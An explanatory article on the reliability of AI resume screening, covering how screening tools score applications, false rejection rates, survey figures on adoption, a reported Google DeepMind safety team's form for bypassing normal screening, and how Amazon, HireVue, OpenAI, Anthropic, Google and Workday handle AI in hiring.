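# The reliability of AI resume screening and the doubts of AI developers

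## How does software decide which applications a recruiter reads?

Resume screening is the stage of hiring when an employer decides which applications to consider further and which to reject. Recruiters once read, or at least skimmed, every application. Many employers now use screening tools for part of this work. These tools are software that filters, scores or ranks applications before a person decides on them. They turn away some people who could have done the job, and in August 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Google DeepMind safety team had warned its own applicants of that risk.

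Employers buy these tools mostly because they receive so many applications. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026), an analysis of more than 109 million applications from January 2021 to March 2026 for the recruiting software company Ashby, found 291 applications per hire at the end of that period. The early 2021 figure is roughly 100 in the text and 121 in the accompanying chart, so the number grew between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold. Over the same years, the share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to 4.7% for business jobs and 3.6% for technical ones. Greenhouse, another platform, counted about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly three times the 2017 number, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*. Fortune (2026) reported an average of around 254 by July 2026. Both companies count only their own customers, who may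 differ from employers such as hospitals or hardware stores. Google received over 3 million applications in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Some of the growth comes from automated applications. Greenhouse's chief executive told Fortune that a job seeker can pay about $20 for a program that applies to as many listings as they like.

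### The path of one application

An application first goes into an applicant tracking system, the database and workflow software that receives and stores applications. The system may include a screening tool. If it doesn't, a person has to go through the applications.

The software first extracts the text from the applicant's file and tries to organize it into a structured record, with employers, dates, degrees and skills each in their own field. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, call this step parsing and describe it as still difficult, because people lay out and phrase their resumes in so many ways. Parsing doesn't reject anyone, but if the parser misses a job listed in a side column, every later step works on a resume without that job.

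Application forms often contain knockout questions, such as whether the applicant holds a nursing license or has the right to work in the country, and a wrong answer leads to automatic rejection. Filters on the resume itself can have the same effect. For *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed employers that use software to filter or rank applicants. For middle-skill jobs, 48% of these employers filtered out people whose work history had a gap of more than six months. The recruiter never sees those applications, whatever else the resumes contain.

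The software scores or ranks the applications that pass the filters. Many tools then reject applications that score below a threshold or leave them out of the recruiter's view. The rest go into the recruiter's queue, usually with the highest scores first.

Recruiters may not read every application that the software passes on to them. Jamie Kohn of the advisory firm Gartner told SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, that a recruiter with 200 resumes does not look at all of them, but scans for key words and picks a few. Kohn was describing hiring without AI, but the same limit applies to a ranked list. A recruiter who stops at the fiftieth name has in effect set a threshold there, although nobody chose it and it isn't in the software's settings. It also changes with the recruiter's workload. An application can therefore go unread because it failed a knockout question or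 filter, scored below the software's threshold, or was too far down the list, and the applicant usually has no way to tell which.

### Four kinds of tool

Screening tools differ mainly in how they arrive at a score.

Keyword rules are the oldest method. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), early applicant tracking systems looked for exact matches with the required skills or job titles and scored a resume by how often those terms occurred. An employer can also write rules that require something, such as a welding certificate, or exclude something, such as a criminal conviction. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it rejected an applicant. But a keyword rule matches only its exact wording, so a search for "accounts payable" misses an applicant who wrote "supplier invoices".

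Text-similarity matching compares the whole resume with the whole job description. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no overlap. In an older version, TF–IDF, each entry stands for one word and equals the number of times the word occurs in the text multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. If 20 resumes in 1,000 contain "actuarial" and 900 contain "team", one "actuarial" weighs about 37 times as much as one "team". Newer tools use embeddings, vectors that a neural network has learned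 from large amounts of text, in which "supplier invoices" should be close to "accounts payable". Embeddings capture meaning better than word counts do, but nobody can tell from them why two texts were rated similar.

To build a trained classifier, a developer collects old applications or the resumes of current staff, labels each one (hired or not, rated highly or not) and fits a statistical model to find which features go with the good label. For each new resume, the model estimates the probability of that label, which becomes the resume's score. The meaning of the score depends mostly on the label. A model fitted to past hiring decisions predicts whom the company's recruiters would have picked, and only indirectly who would do the job well. Fuller and colleagues warn that such predictions can magnify any bias in those decisions.

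The newest tools use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software sends the model the resume, the job description and written instructions for judging, called a prompt, and the model returns a score, often with reasons. The employer needs no training data of its own. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for judging resumes in Japanese job hunting, the prompt combines a persona for the model to adopt, fixed criteria for a good resume and a selection of sample resumes. The model runs on the company's own machines, which keeps applicants' personal data away from commercial AI services. Punzi and colleagues point out that a single exchange with a language model can replace extraction, comparison and scoring. This makes such tools quick to build but hard to inspect, particularly when the model's maker keeps its code and data private. An update to the model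 can also change the scores even if the employer changes nothing.

Many employers use more than one method on the same application. In the systems that Fuller and colleagues describe, the software first filters out applicants who don't meet a hard requirement, such as a degree or license, then ranks the rest by experience or key words.

### Model maker, tool vendor and employer

When screening software uses a language model, three parties can contribute to one rejection. One company trains the model, another builds the screening tool on top of it, and the employer buys the tool and runs it on applicants. The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and it gives different duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the finished system and the "deployer" who uses it.

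One organization can fill several of these roles. Punzi and colleagues analyze a case in which a bank builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, and its own human resources department uses the tool. A company like Google, which trains language models, writes software and hires many people, can fill all three roles. Below, "developer" means whoever builds the model or the tool, not the employer that uses it.

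The model maker, the tool's provider and the employer each know something that the others do not. A model maker knows how it trained the model, but it does not know the job. The AI Act requires it to give the tool's provider only fairly high-level documentation, while the provider remains responsible for showing that the finished system complies. The employer chooses the criteria, so two employers with the same product can reject quite different people. At the cybersecurity company Huntress, recruiting manager Erin Bortz told IT Brew, a bought-in tool called Endorsed can suggest key words from a job description, and a recruiter then adds or corrects criteria and reviews the results again.

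### Validity, reliability and false rejection

Whether a screening tool works depends on at least its validity and its reliability. Validity is how well the tool's scores track what they are meant to measure, here the ability to do the job. Reliability, in the narrow sense that test designers use, is whether the tool gives the same result for the same applicant each time. A program that scored resumes by their length would be perfectly reliable but almost useless for judging an applicant's ability to do the job.

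An unreliable tool can be valid only up to a point. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test's scores and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If two runs of a tool over the same resumes correlate at 0.49, its scores can correlate with job performance at 0.7 at most.

People who ask whether AI screening is "reliable" usually want to know whether it rejects qualified applicants. Such a rejection is called a false rejection, and the false rejection rate is the share of all qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people apply and 500 of them are qualified. The tool passes 1,000 applications to the recruiter and rejects the other 9,000.

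| | Passed to recruiter | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Not qualified | 650 | 8,850 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The tool rejected 150 of the 500 qualified applicants, a false rejection rate of 30%. Those 150 people made up only 1.7% of the 9,000 rejected applicants. "The share wrongly rejected" could describe either figure, so the two are easy to confuse. Employers are more likely to come across the smaller one. A manager who checks 200 rejected resumes and finds three or four good ones may conclude that the tool rarely makes mistakes, even though it rejects 30% of qualified applicants.

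The 1.7% is low mainly because few applicants were qualified. A lottery that passed 1,000 applications at random would reject about 450 of the 500 qualified people, a false rejection rate of 90%, but only 5% of the applicants it rejected would be qualified. Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. The tool in the example is right about 9,200 of 10,000 applications, or 92%, while a tool that rejected everybody would be right about 95%.

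The imaginary tool is still useful. Of the applications it passes on, 35% come from qualified people, compared with 5% in the original pool, so it saves the recruiter a great deal of reading. But the recruiter sees only those 1,000 applications. In a real company, nobody would know that the tool had missed 150 qualified applicants, because nobody would have examined the other 9,000 applications.

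### How many employers use such tools

The common claim that 90% of employers use software to screen applicants seems to go back to Fuller and colleagues. In January and February 2020, they surveyed 2,275 senior leaders at organizations with 50 or more employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They reported that more than 90% of employers used a recruitment management system to initially "filter or rank" candidates (94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones). But they also reported that only 63% of the surveyed employers had such a system. The higher percentages can therefore only be shares of that group, or about 58–59% of everyone surveyed.

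Later articles repeated the figure without its qualifications. American City & County's *Recruiting 'hidden workers' can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity* printed a version of the sentence with "(automated system)" in place of the type of software. The news site Verdict attributed the figure to a 2019 study in which 90% of employers used both an applicant tracking system and a recruitment management system. The World Economic Forum, which had covered the Harvard report in *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters* (2021), wrote in 2025 that more than 90% of employers filter or rank applications automatically and that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening. It named no source for either number. In *Hidden Workers*, 88% is the share of employers who said that their process screened out qualified high-skill candidates. By June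 2026, Stoller had written in *Robots screening robots* (2026) that nearly 90% of companies were "using AI to screen candidates", again without a source.

The original number covers mid-sized and large employers that already owned a particular kind of software before the pandemic and used it to filter or rank applications. An employer that had only set a degree requirement in the software's settings would be included. The number does not show that 90% of employers use AI, or that they let software reject anyone.

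More recent surveys report lower AI use, but their figures differ. SHRM surveyed 1,908 human resources professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of their organizations used AI in recruiting. Across human resources as a whole, 39% of all organizations and 60% of the very large ones used it. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in March that 35% of 1,000 US hiring managers used AI for screening or ranking, based on a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells resume-building software. In June, Resume Genius published a figure of 58% for resume screening. Adoption is unlikely to have risen that much in three months, so the difference is probably due more to the questions and the respondents, who in June included other members of hiring teams. In the European Union, only 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, according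 to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

Far fewer surveys ask whether the software can turn people away. In the survey that Bramwell reported, 19% of managers said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that humans set, and another 6% said that it can advance or reject people with limited human review. The combined 25% may be an undercount, since managers do not always know what their software does. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, as quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, was that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Chambers says these employers do not realize it.

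## What did a Google DeepMind team tell applicants about Google's screening?

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, was asking its job applicants to fill in an extra form alongside the normal application. The team works on preventing severe harm from future AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The fullest version of Bloomberg's article is *Google's AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable*, a reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

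Bloomberg saw a document in which the team gave its reasons. The team wrote that, with the existing "applications system", there was a "non-trivial probability" that an applicant's CV would be "screened out incorrectly" or arrive too late, but that "a real human on the team" would see the application of anyone who filled in the form. It also asked readers, in capital letters, not to share the document widely. On the form, the team warned that its human readers "get really tired of reading LLM [large language model] answers" and advised candidates that they would make a stronger case without AI's help.

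A Google DeepMind spokesperson denied that the company's systems filter out applicants incorrectly. The spokesperson said the team had set up the form "to go past the recruiter review" and get resumes directly to its members, and that there were "no shortcuts to getting hired".

The denial can't be literally true. Google received 3 million applications for about 20,000 roles in 2024, according to Stanford (2026), or roughly 150 for each role. No employer that rejects 149 of every 150 applicants, most of them based on a resume, gets every decision right. The spokesperson may only have meant that the software works as Google intends.

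The team's warning is vague too. "Non-trivial" could mean 2% or 30%, and it covers both wrong rejections and late arrivals, so even an exact number would not give the false rejection rate. Bloomberg did not report how the team reached this view. A team that sees only the applications that reach it would mostly learn of wrong rejections by chance, for example when a researcher asks about a friend's application. The form could produce better evidence, because people who use it also apply in the normal way. The team could count the applicants it wanted to interview whom the normal process had rejected. Bloomberg's article does not include such a count.

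### Where AI enters the story

The team did not mention AI in the sentences that Bloomberg quoted about the risk. An "applications system" could be software, or the whole arrangement of forms, recruiters and queues. Bloomberg was paraphrasing when it said the company's "internal AI systems" might automatically screen people out. "Unreliable" comes from the headline, which also appears above the Bloomberg text in Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, so they may have relied on passages they did not quote, but this can't be checked from the article alone.

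The promise of "a real human on the team" may mean a team member rather than a recruiter, although "a real human" does sound like a contrast with a machine. The team has also used similar wording in public to ask for plain writing. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) asked applicants to the team for a short note in blunt language and told them that a real person would read it, one "who is made sad by jargon and empty phrases". They also wrote "We then screen CVs and people's notes" about their own reading, so the team's warning that a CV may be "screened out" doesn't necessarily mean that a program does it.

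Nothing in the reporting suggests that the team built Google's hiring software. Google's ad for the team's research engineers, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), lists their duties as research on alignment methods, control systems and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). The team knows a great deal about AI, but here it relied on the recruiting office to send it candidates, as any other department would.

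The team isn't opposed to AI in hiring. Farquhar and Shah let candidates use coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, in all engineering interviews, and they expect most candidates who don't use them to fail.

### Why a resume tells this team so little

Farquhar and Shah say they want people who think that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and who feel a responsibility to do something about it. They call this mission alignment and find it "especially hard to assess" from CVs alone. So they ask applicants to use the cover letter field of the application form to upload one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to work with the team.

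Google as a whole cares much less about that field. An undated copy of Google's *How we hire* tells applicants that cover letters are not required and "may or may not be considered". If a physicist has spent a year teaching herself AI safety and explains this only in her cover letter, a recruiter or program that skips the letter will see only a physicist's resume.

The formal requirements cause a similar problem. In the July ad, Google asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience working with research teams. Farquhar and Shah wrote that applicants don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, and that they prefer to hire excellent people and then adapt the team to them. Someone with two outstanding years of experience could be the person they want, but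 a screener who applied the ad strictly would reject them. The team would consider that person "incorrectly" rejected, even though the decision followed the written requirements. If many of the disputed cases are like this, the team and the spokesperson could both be telling the truth.

### A filter, a recruiter or a slow queue

The warning has at least three possible explanations: an automated filter rejects good applicants, recruiters reject them, or applications take too long. More than one could be true.

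Google warns on its help page *Apply for a job* that its resume parser sometimes gets incomplete or inaccurate data, and it advises applicants to fill in missing fields by hand. If the parser missed a job, an applicant with three years of experience could appear to have two. Software could also reject applicants without using AI. 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind招聘“避开自家AI”？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, cites a former Google recruiter who said publicly in May that applicant tracking systems rely on screening questions set by recruiters, not on machine learning that rejects people on its own. This account is second-hand, and the recruiter may have been describing such systems in general. If it holds for Google, an applicant's answer to one of those questions could still lead to automatic rejection.

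Google's descriptions of its own process suggest that people screen applications. On the help page, it tells applicants that its recruiters "carefully assess your skills and experience". In an undated guide for candidates, Google DeepMind writes that its Talent Acquisition team reviews applications. Google's *Applicant and Candidate Privacy Policy*, last updated in September 2024, lists assessing applicants' skills against its job openings among the uses of their data, without mentioning automated rejection.

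These are general assurances, though, and Google could give all of them even if a filter removed some applications before a recruiter saw them. The British regulator's findings suggest that an employer can rely on automated decisions without realizing it, so a company's silence about such decisions is weak evidence that it doesn't use them.

The spokesperson's reply fits the second explanation best. If the form goes "past the recruiter review", a recruiter normally reviews applications before the team sees them. The number of applications doesn't rule this out. At one minute each, 3 million applications take 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 25 full-time recruiters, which Google can afford. But one minute isn't long enough to understand an unusual career, and a recruiter probably knows less than the team about who is good at AI safety research. The main evidence against this explanation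 is Bloomberg's paraphrase, written by people who had seen the document.

Delay is the most secure part of the explanation because the team named it. Farquhar and Shah told applicants that hiring usually takes at least a couple of months and that they were working hard to shorten it. Google DeepMind says its interview process takes 4 to 10 weeks, or longer if interviewers aren't available. If an applicant has to answer another offer, an application that arrives late may have the same result as a rejection. But delay can't explain the words "screened out incorrectly".

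The public evidence therefore points to recruiters more than to AI, and more still to some mixture of recruiters, fixed requirements and delay. This conclusion is only probable, and it rests mostly on statements from Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

The form would help under any of the three explanations because it skips everything between the applicant and the team. Unlike referrals, it gives a second chance to people whom nobody on the staff knows. Google DeepMind allows employees to refer only people whose work they can vouch for, not strangers who contact them online. A second chance matters because Google makes applicants wait 90 days before they apply for the same job again. But the form can't work for everyone, because if every applicant filled it in, the team would have to read every application. Farquhar and Shah already ask people not to email them because they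 can't answer everyone. The extra work may be why the team didn't want the document shared.

### What Google sells and what it uses

Bloomberg compared the team's document with Google's advertising. On its page for human resources departments, Google promotes Gemini, its AI model, as a way to save time on drafting job postings, "evaluating resumes" and forecasting hiring needs. In a separate guide for the same customers, Google offers Gemini's help with the "entire hiring pipeline" and tells users who dislike its first suggestion that they can ask it to try again. This is harmless for a draft job posting, but a recruiter who did it with a resume evaluation would be choosing which of several answers to believe.

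The contrast is awkward for Google, but the team's warning is not a test of the Gemini features that Google sells. Bloomberg did not report that the "applications system" in the document runs on those features, and the team may never have tried them on a resume.

In interviews, Google's recruiting managers have mostly described using AI to find candidates. For *How Google Cloud’s HR team used AI to transform their recruiting process*, Burleigh (2024) interviewed Tracey Arnish, head of human resources at Google's cloud computing division. Her department's recruiters used AI to find matches for an open position in a database of millions of people who had applied in the past few years. This took minutes instead of hours. They also used Gemini to collect and summarize interviewers' comments. Brian Ong, Google's vice president of recruiting, described a similar use of AI in *How Google recruiters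 are using and experimenting with AI tools* (Cohen, 2025). The company's applicant tracking system contains AI that picks out past applicants who are "more likely to respond" if a recruiter contacts them.

A search like this mainly creates opportunities, so somebody the software overlooks misses a possible email, a smaller loss than being rejected by a screening tool for a job they applied for. Ong also hoped to reduce the number of applications that recruiters must sift through by offering candidates an AI feature that matches their resumes to suitable roles. This implies that recruiters were still sifting through applications in late 2025. It doesn't show what Google did nine months later, in August 2026, and neither manager gave a full list of the company's tools.

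### How the story grew

Other outlets soon dropped Bloomberg's caveats. Allwork.Space's *Google DeepMind Warns Applicants Its AI Could Reject Their Resumes By Mistake* (2026) uses "reportedly" often in its text, but its headline attributes the warning to the whole company, which had denied it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, recorded an August 12 Futurism headline claiming that Google's HR AI had been throwing qualified people's resumes "Straight Into the Trash", but the sentences Bloomberg quoted describe a probability and don't mention anyone who was rejected. TechFeed itself first attributed the request to Google DeepMind's HR team, although the form bypasses that kind of staff. Flanagan (2026), in *Google’s AGI Safety and Alignment Team Built a Workaround*, wrote that the team had advised "internal candidates", which would mean Google employees who want to change jobs, but the advice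 was for outside applicants.

The most official-looking entry is on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a public record of AI incidents. *Google DeepMind Safety Team Bypasses Unreliable AI Hiring Filters* describes the harm to applicants as "realized, not just potential", because the team warned applicants and "the company has taken steps to mitigate it". But a warning about a risk doesn't prove that the harm has happened, and the team created the form, while the company denied the problem. The OECD labels both the summary and this reasoning "AI generated" and asks readers not to report them as its official views. The entry is a program's interpretation of news coverage, though readers could easily mistake it for a second source confirming Bloomberg's account.

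## What do other AI developers say and do about hiring with AI?

The Google DeepMind document contains one team's opinion of one company's system. There is more evidence in what other developers have said and done. Amazon abandoned a resume-ranking engine, but it now screens some applicants with its own machine learning and says that this works well. HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, removed facial analysis from its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit how customers may use their models in hiring, and Anthropic doesn't let its own model make hiring decisions. Vendors such as Workday say that their software doesn't decide anything.

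A developer might back away from a hiring tool because the tool makes mistakes, or because the developer fears lawsuits or bad press. Only the first reason would be much evidence about false rejections, and companies rarely state their reasons plainly.

### Amazon's resume engine

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on accounts from five people who knew the project. Beginning in 2014, a team at Amazon's engineering office in Edinburgh built software to find promising candidates on the web and review applicants' resumes. It gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 resumes and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire.

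The team, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. It taught each model to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. The team trained the models on ten years of resumes sent to Amazon, most of them by men. By 2015, the company realized that the models weren't rating men and women alike for software developer and other technical jobs. The models marked down resumes with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

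The models also gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing code. If nearly every applicant lists a skill, it can't help a model distinguish successful applicants from the rest, even if the job requires it. The models had to rely on other differences, and they favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' resumes. Using so many models may have made this worse, because each could learn from only part of the ten years of resumes, and some of the 50,000 terms will correlate with success by chance. The effect of using so many models is a guess, since Dastin doesn't report how many resumes each one had.

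Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other, equally discriminatory ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that came back "almost at random". Amazon's executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017.

The near-random results matter more for the question of false rejections than the bias Reuters put in its headline. A model can consistently favor men's vocabulary and still predict almost nothing about who can do the job. If Dastin's sources are right, Amazon dropped the engine at least partly because it didn't work, which makes this case the clearest evidence in this record of a developer's doubts about accuracy.

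Still, all five sources were anonymous. Amazon declined to discuss the engine's problems and said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", although it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The sources also said that recruiters never relied only on the rankings, so it isn't clear that anyone missed out on a job because of the engine. The engine also belongs to an older generation of software. A language model that reads a resume today doesn't have to learn from Amazon's past applicants what a good engineer looks like. One source told Dastin that a new Amazon team in Edinburgh was already trying automated screening again.

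### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue records candidates as they answer a fixed set of questions, and its software can score the recordings. This usually happens after resume screening, but both are meant to predict who will do the job well. In 2018, when Dastin interviewed its chief executive, Kevin Parker, HireVue was analyzing speech and facial expressions and presented this as a way to rely less on resumes. It stopped analyzing faces in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021).

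HireVue said it dropped facial monitoring because nonverbal data no longer added much to its models' predictions. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021), for *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that this data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Most of the predictive power came from what candidates said. In the company's announcement, *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) attributed the change to software becoming much better at analyzing language. The feature may therefore have been more useful in 2018 than in 2020.

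Public relations played a part too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 about HireVue's assessments, which EPIC (2021) called "unproven, invasive, and prone to bias". Parker told Kahn that, given people's concerns about bias, the small gain from nonverbal data wasn't worth it. HireVue probably found it easy to give in to its critics because it had measured the feature and found that it added almost nothing. It kept the rest of the assessment, and EPIC objected that the company would go on analyzing speech, intonation and behavior.

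HireVue also published the result of an outside audit by the firm ORCAA, which found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". A tool can treat groups equally and still predict performance badly, so this finding doesn't show that the remaining scores are valid. In early 2021, only about 20% of HireVue's customers had chosen the scoring feature, Parker told Kahn, and the others had people review the videos.

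### What the model makers allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers use their models in hiring, with conditions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. The October 2025 version had "decisions" instead of "actions". OpenAI now defines the term to include submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's interests. An AI agent that moves applications into a rejected folder would be hard to defend under the new wording, even if the employer says it makes the real decision later.

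Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" among its high-risk uses. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Before an employer acts on the AI's recommendation, someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The employer must also tell applicants that it used AI, though it needn't name the model.

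Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, is the loosest of the three. Google forbids automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision", and gives employment as its first example. Supervision could mean that a manager checks weekly totals without reading any applications.

The difference matters most for ranked lists. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and rejects the rest unread. Anthropic treats the ranking itself as a recommendation that needs meaningful review, so this arguably breaks its rules. Google's rules may allow this if the recruiter set up the ranking and could step in at any time. OpenAI doesn't define "human review", so its rule could be read as allowing or forbidding the practice.

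Even Anthropic's rules don't cover fixed rules that require no judgment from the model, which would exempt most knockout questions. They also don't cover summaries that aren't themselves the final recommendation, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's one relevant job may get them rejected as surely as a low score.

All three policies are weak evidence about how accurately AI screens resumes. The companies apply the same conditions to fields such as housing, insurance and medicine, which they choose by how much a bad decision could hurt someone. None of the policies gives an error rate for resume screening or requires employers to find out how many qualified applicants they reject.

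The changes in wording don't follow the models' abilities either. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed "resume screening, hiring tools" as high-risk and required professional review. From September 2025, its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, which arguably exempted a vendor's ranking tool for recruiters. The current policy has no such limit. Anthropic's models improved throughout this period, while its rule became looser and then stricter. The company attributed the 2025 change to growing business use and didn't mention errors.

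An older version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* barred automated decisions in fields such as employment and didn't mention supervision. When Google added a mention of supervision in December 2024, it said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was introducing no new policies, so it had presumably never read the older sentence as a complete ban.

The policies look mostly like legal caution, with some real concern for the people affected. Under them, customers can't leave a hiring decision entirely to these companies' models, however good the models become at other work.

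### "None of the decisions"

Workday, a vendor of screening tools whose human resources software more than 11,500 organizations use, has said repeatedly that its AI doesn't decide who gets hired. The company wrote in *Trust by Design* that the AI "is not designed to automatically reject candidates", and in *AI in Hiring* that it "provides information; it doesn't hire or reject". A spokesperson told ITPro that the tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). In November 2026, defending itself against the plaintiffs in a discrimination lawsuit, the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

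These statements may well be true as worded. One of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares a resume with a job posting, and each customer chooses whether to switch it on. But "not designed to" reject people describes Workday's intention, not what customers do with the result, and a recruiter may never open applications with a poor match. The British regulator's findings suggest that employers don't always realize they rely on automated decisions, so an applicant could lose out even though neither the vendor nor the employer believes it rejected anyone.

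Model makers write similar clauses into their contracts. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking their accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". The clause applies to every use of the software, so it isn't evidence about resume screening in particular. Companies write such terms to limit their liability, and would have reason to even if the software were excellent.

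People with a product to sell more rarely judge the technology itself, but John Jersin did in 2018. He was then a vice president at LinkedIn, which sells employers algorithmic rankings of candidates. He told Dastin that he would not trust any AI system of the day to make a hiring decision on its own, because "the technology is just not ready yet". His statement is eight years old, and it was about complete hiring decisions, which are harder than sorting resumes.

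### How Anthropic hires

In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), Anthropic writes that it uses Claude, its own model, for job descriptions, interview questions, messages to candidates, hiring statistics, interview transcripts and finding people to contact. It also writes that it doesn't "let Claude make hiring decisions", a sentence that was still on its website in late November 2026.

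If the list is complete, Claude doesn't score or rank applications at Anthropic. The sentence about decisions doesn't by itself rule out scoring or ranking, since Workday uses nearly the same words about software that does compare resumes with job postings. Finding people to contact is on the list, and Google's recruiting managers also described this use. Mistakes in such a search do less harm than mistakes in screening, so Anthropic's division of labor would make sense if the company were worried about mistakes, but it doesn't give that reason. Jimmy Gould, its head of talent, wrote that AI in hiring needs careful thought about "fairness and bias" and that the company was still experimenting, as quoted in Burleigh (2025), *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*.

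For a time, Anthropic also told applicants not to use AI. *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that by February 2025 the company's job postings included the instruction "please do not use AI assistants during the application process". Anthropic wanted to learn about applicants' interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well they communicated without help. The rule applied to every job, including sales.

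In July, Anthropic reversed its ban on using AI in job applications. Applicants may now write a first draft and have Claude refine it, but not invent experiences. They still may not use AI in live interviews or most take-home tests unless the company says otherwise. Burleigh suggested that the ban had been hard to enforce, and that it seemed unfair when Anthropic's own recruiters used Claude.

Anthropic imposed the ban, which commentators found ironic, because it was worried about the evidence in applications, not about AI's ability to judge applicants. If a model writes the answer to "why do you want to work here?", the answer gives both human readers and software less information about the applicant, but it doesn't give either a reason to reject qualified people more often. The Google DeepMind team made much the same complaint about its own form.

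### Amazon tries again

Amazon, the company with the most famous failure in AI hiring, now screens applicants with its own AI. On an undated page that was online by April 2025, Amazon says that for some types of roles it uses machine learning to pick out candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their resumes. The other resumes go to the recruiting team. Amazon says the tool increases the number of applicants who reach the next step and eventually join, and that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it is in use, but gives no figures.

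Under this arrangement, the software can advance people but can't reject them. If it overlooks a qualified applicant, a recruiter still gets the resume. This protects applicants better than a general promise of human oversight, because it doesn't depend on a recruiter having time to question a low score. But if the software fills most of the interview slots, the people waiting for a recruiter compete for the few that remain. Amazon says it considers them according to their "likelihood to be successful", but doesn't explain who or what estimates that likelihood. Anthropic's customers couldn't use this arrangement unchanged, because Anthropic requires a person to review recommendations to advance candidates as well as to reject them.

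In April 2026, Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, released a preview of a product that interviews candidates by voice, tests their skills and scores the results. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* describe it as "informed by technology Amazon uses to hire hundreds of thousands of associates annually". AWS aims it at employers with many similar openings, such as warehouses, shops and call centers, and says that recruiters make the final hiring decisions.

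The new product avoids one weakness of the 2014 engine, which inferred ability from the wording of resumes. It asks every candidate questions about the job, in interviews that typically last 10 to 20 minutes. HireVue also found that most of its predictive power came from the content of people's answers. Confidence in a tool like this therefore doesn't justify confidence in software that screens only resumes.

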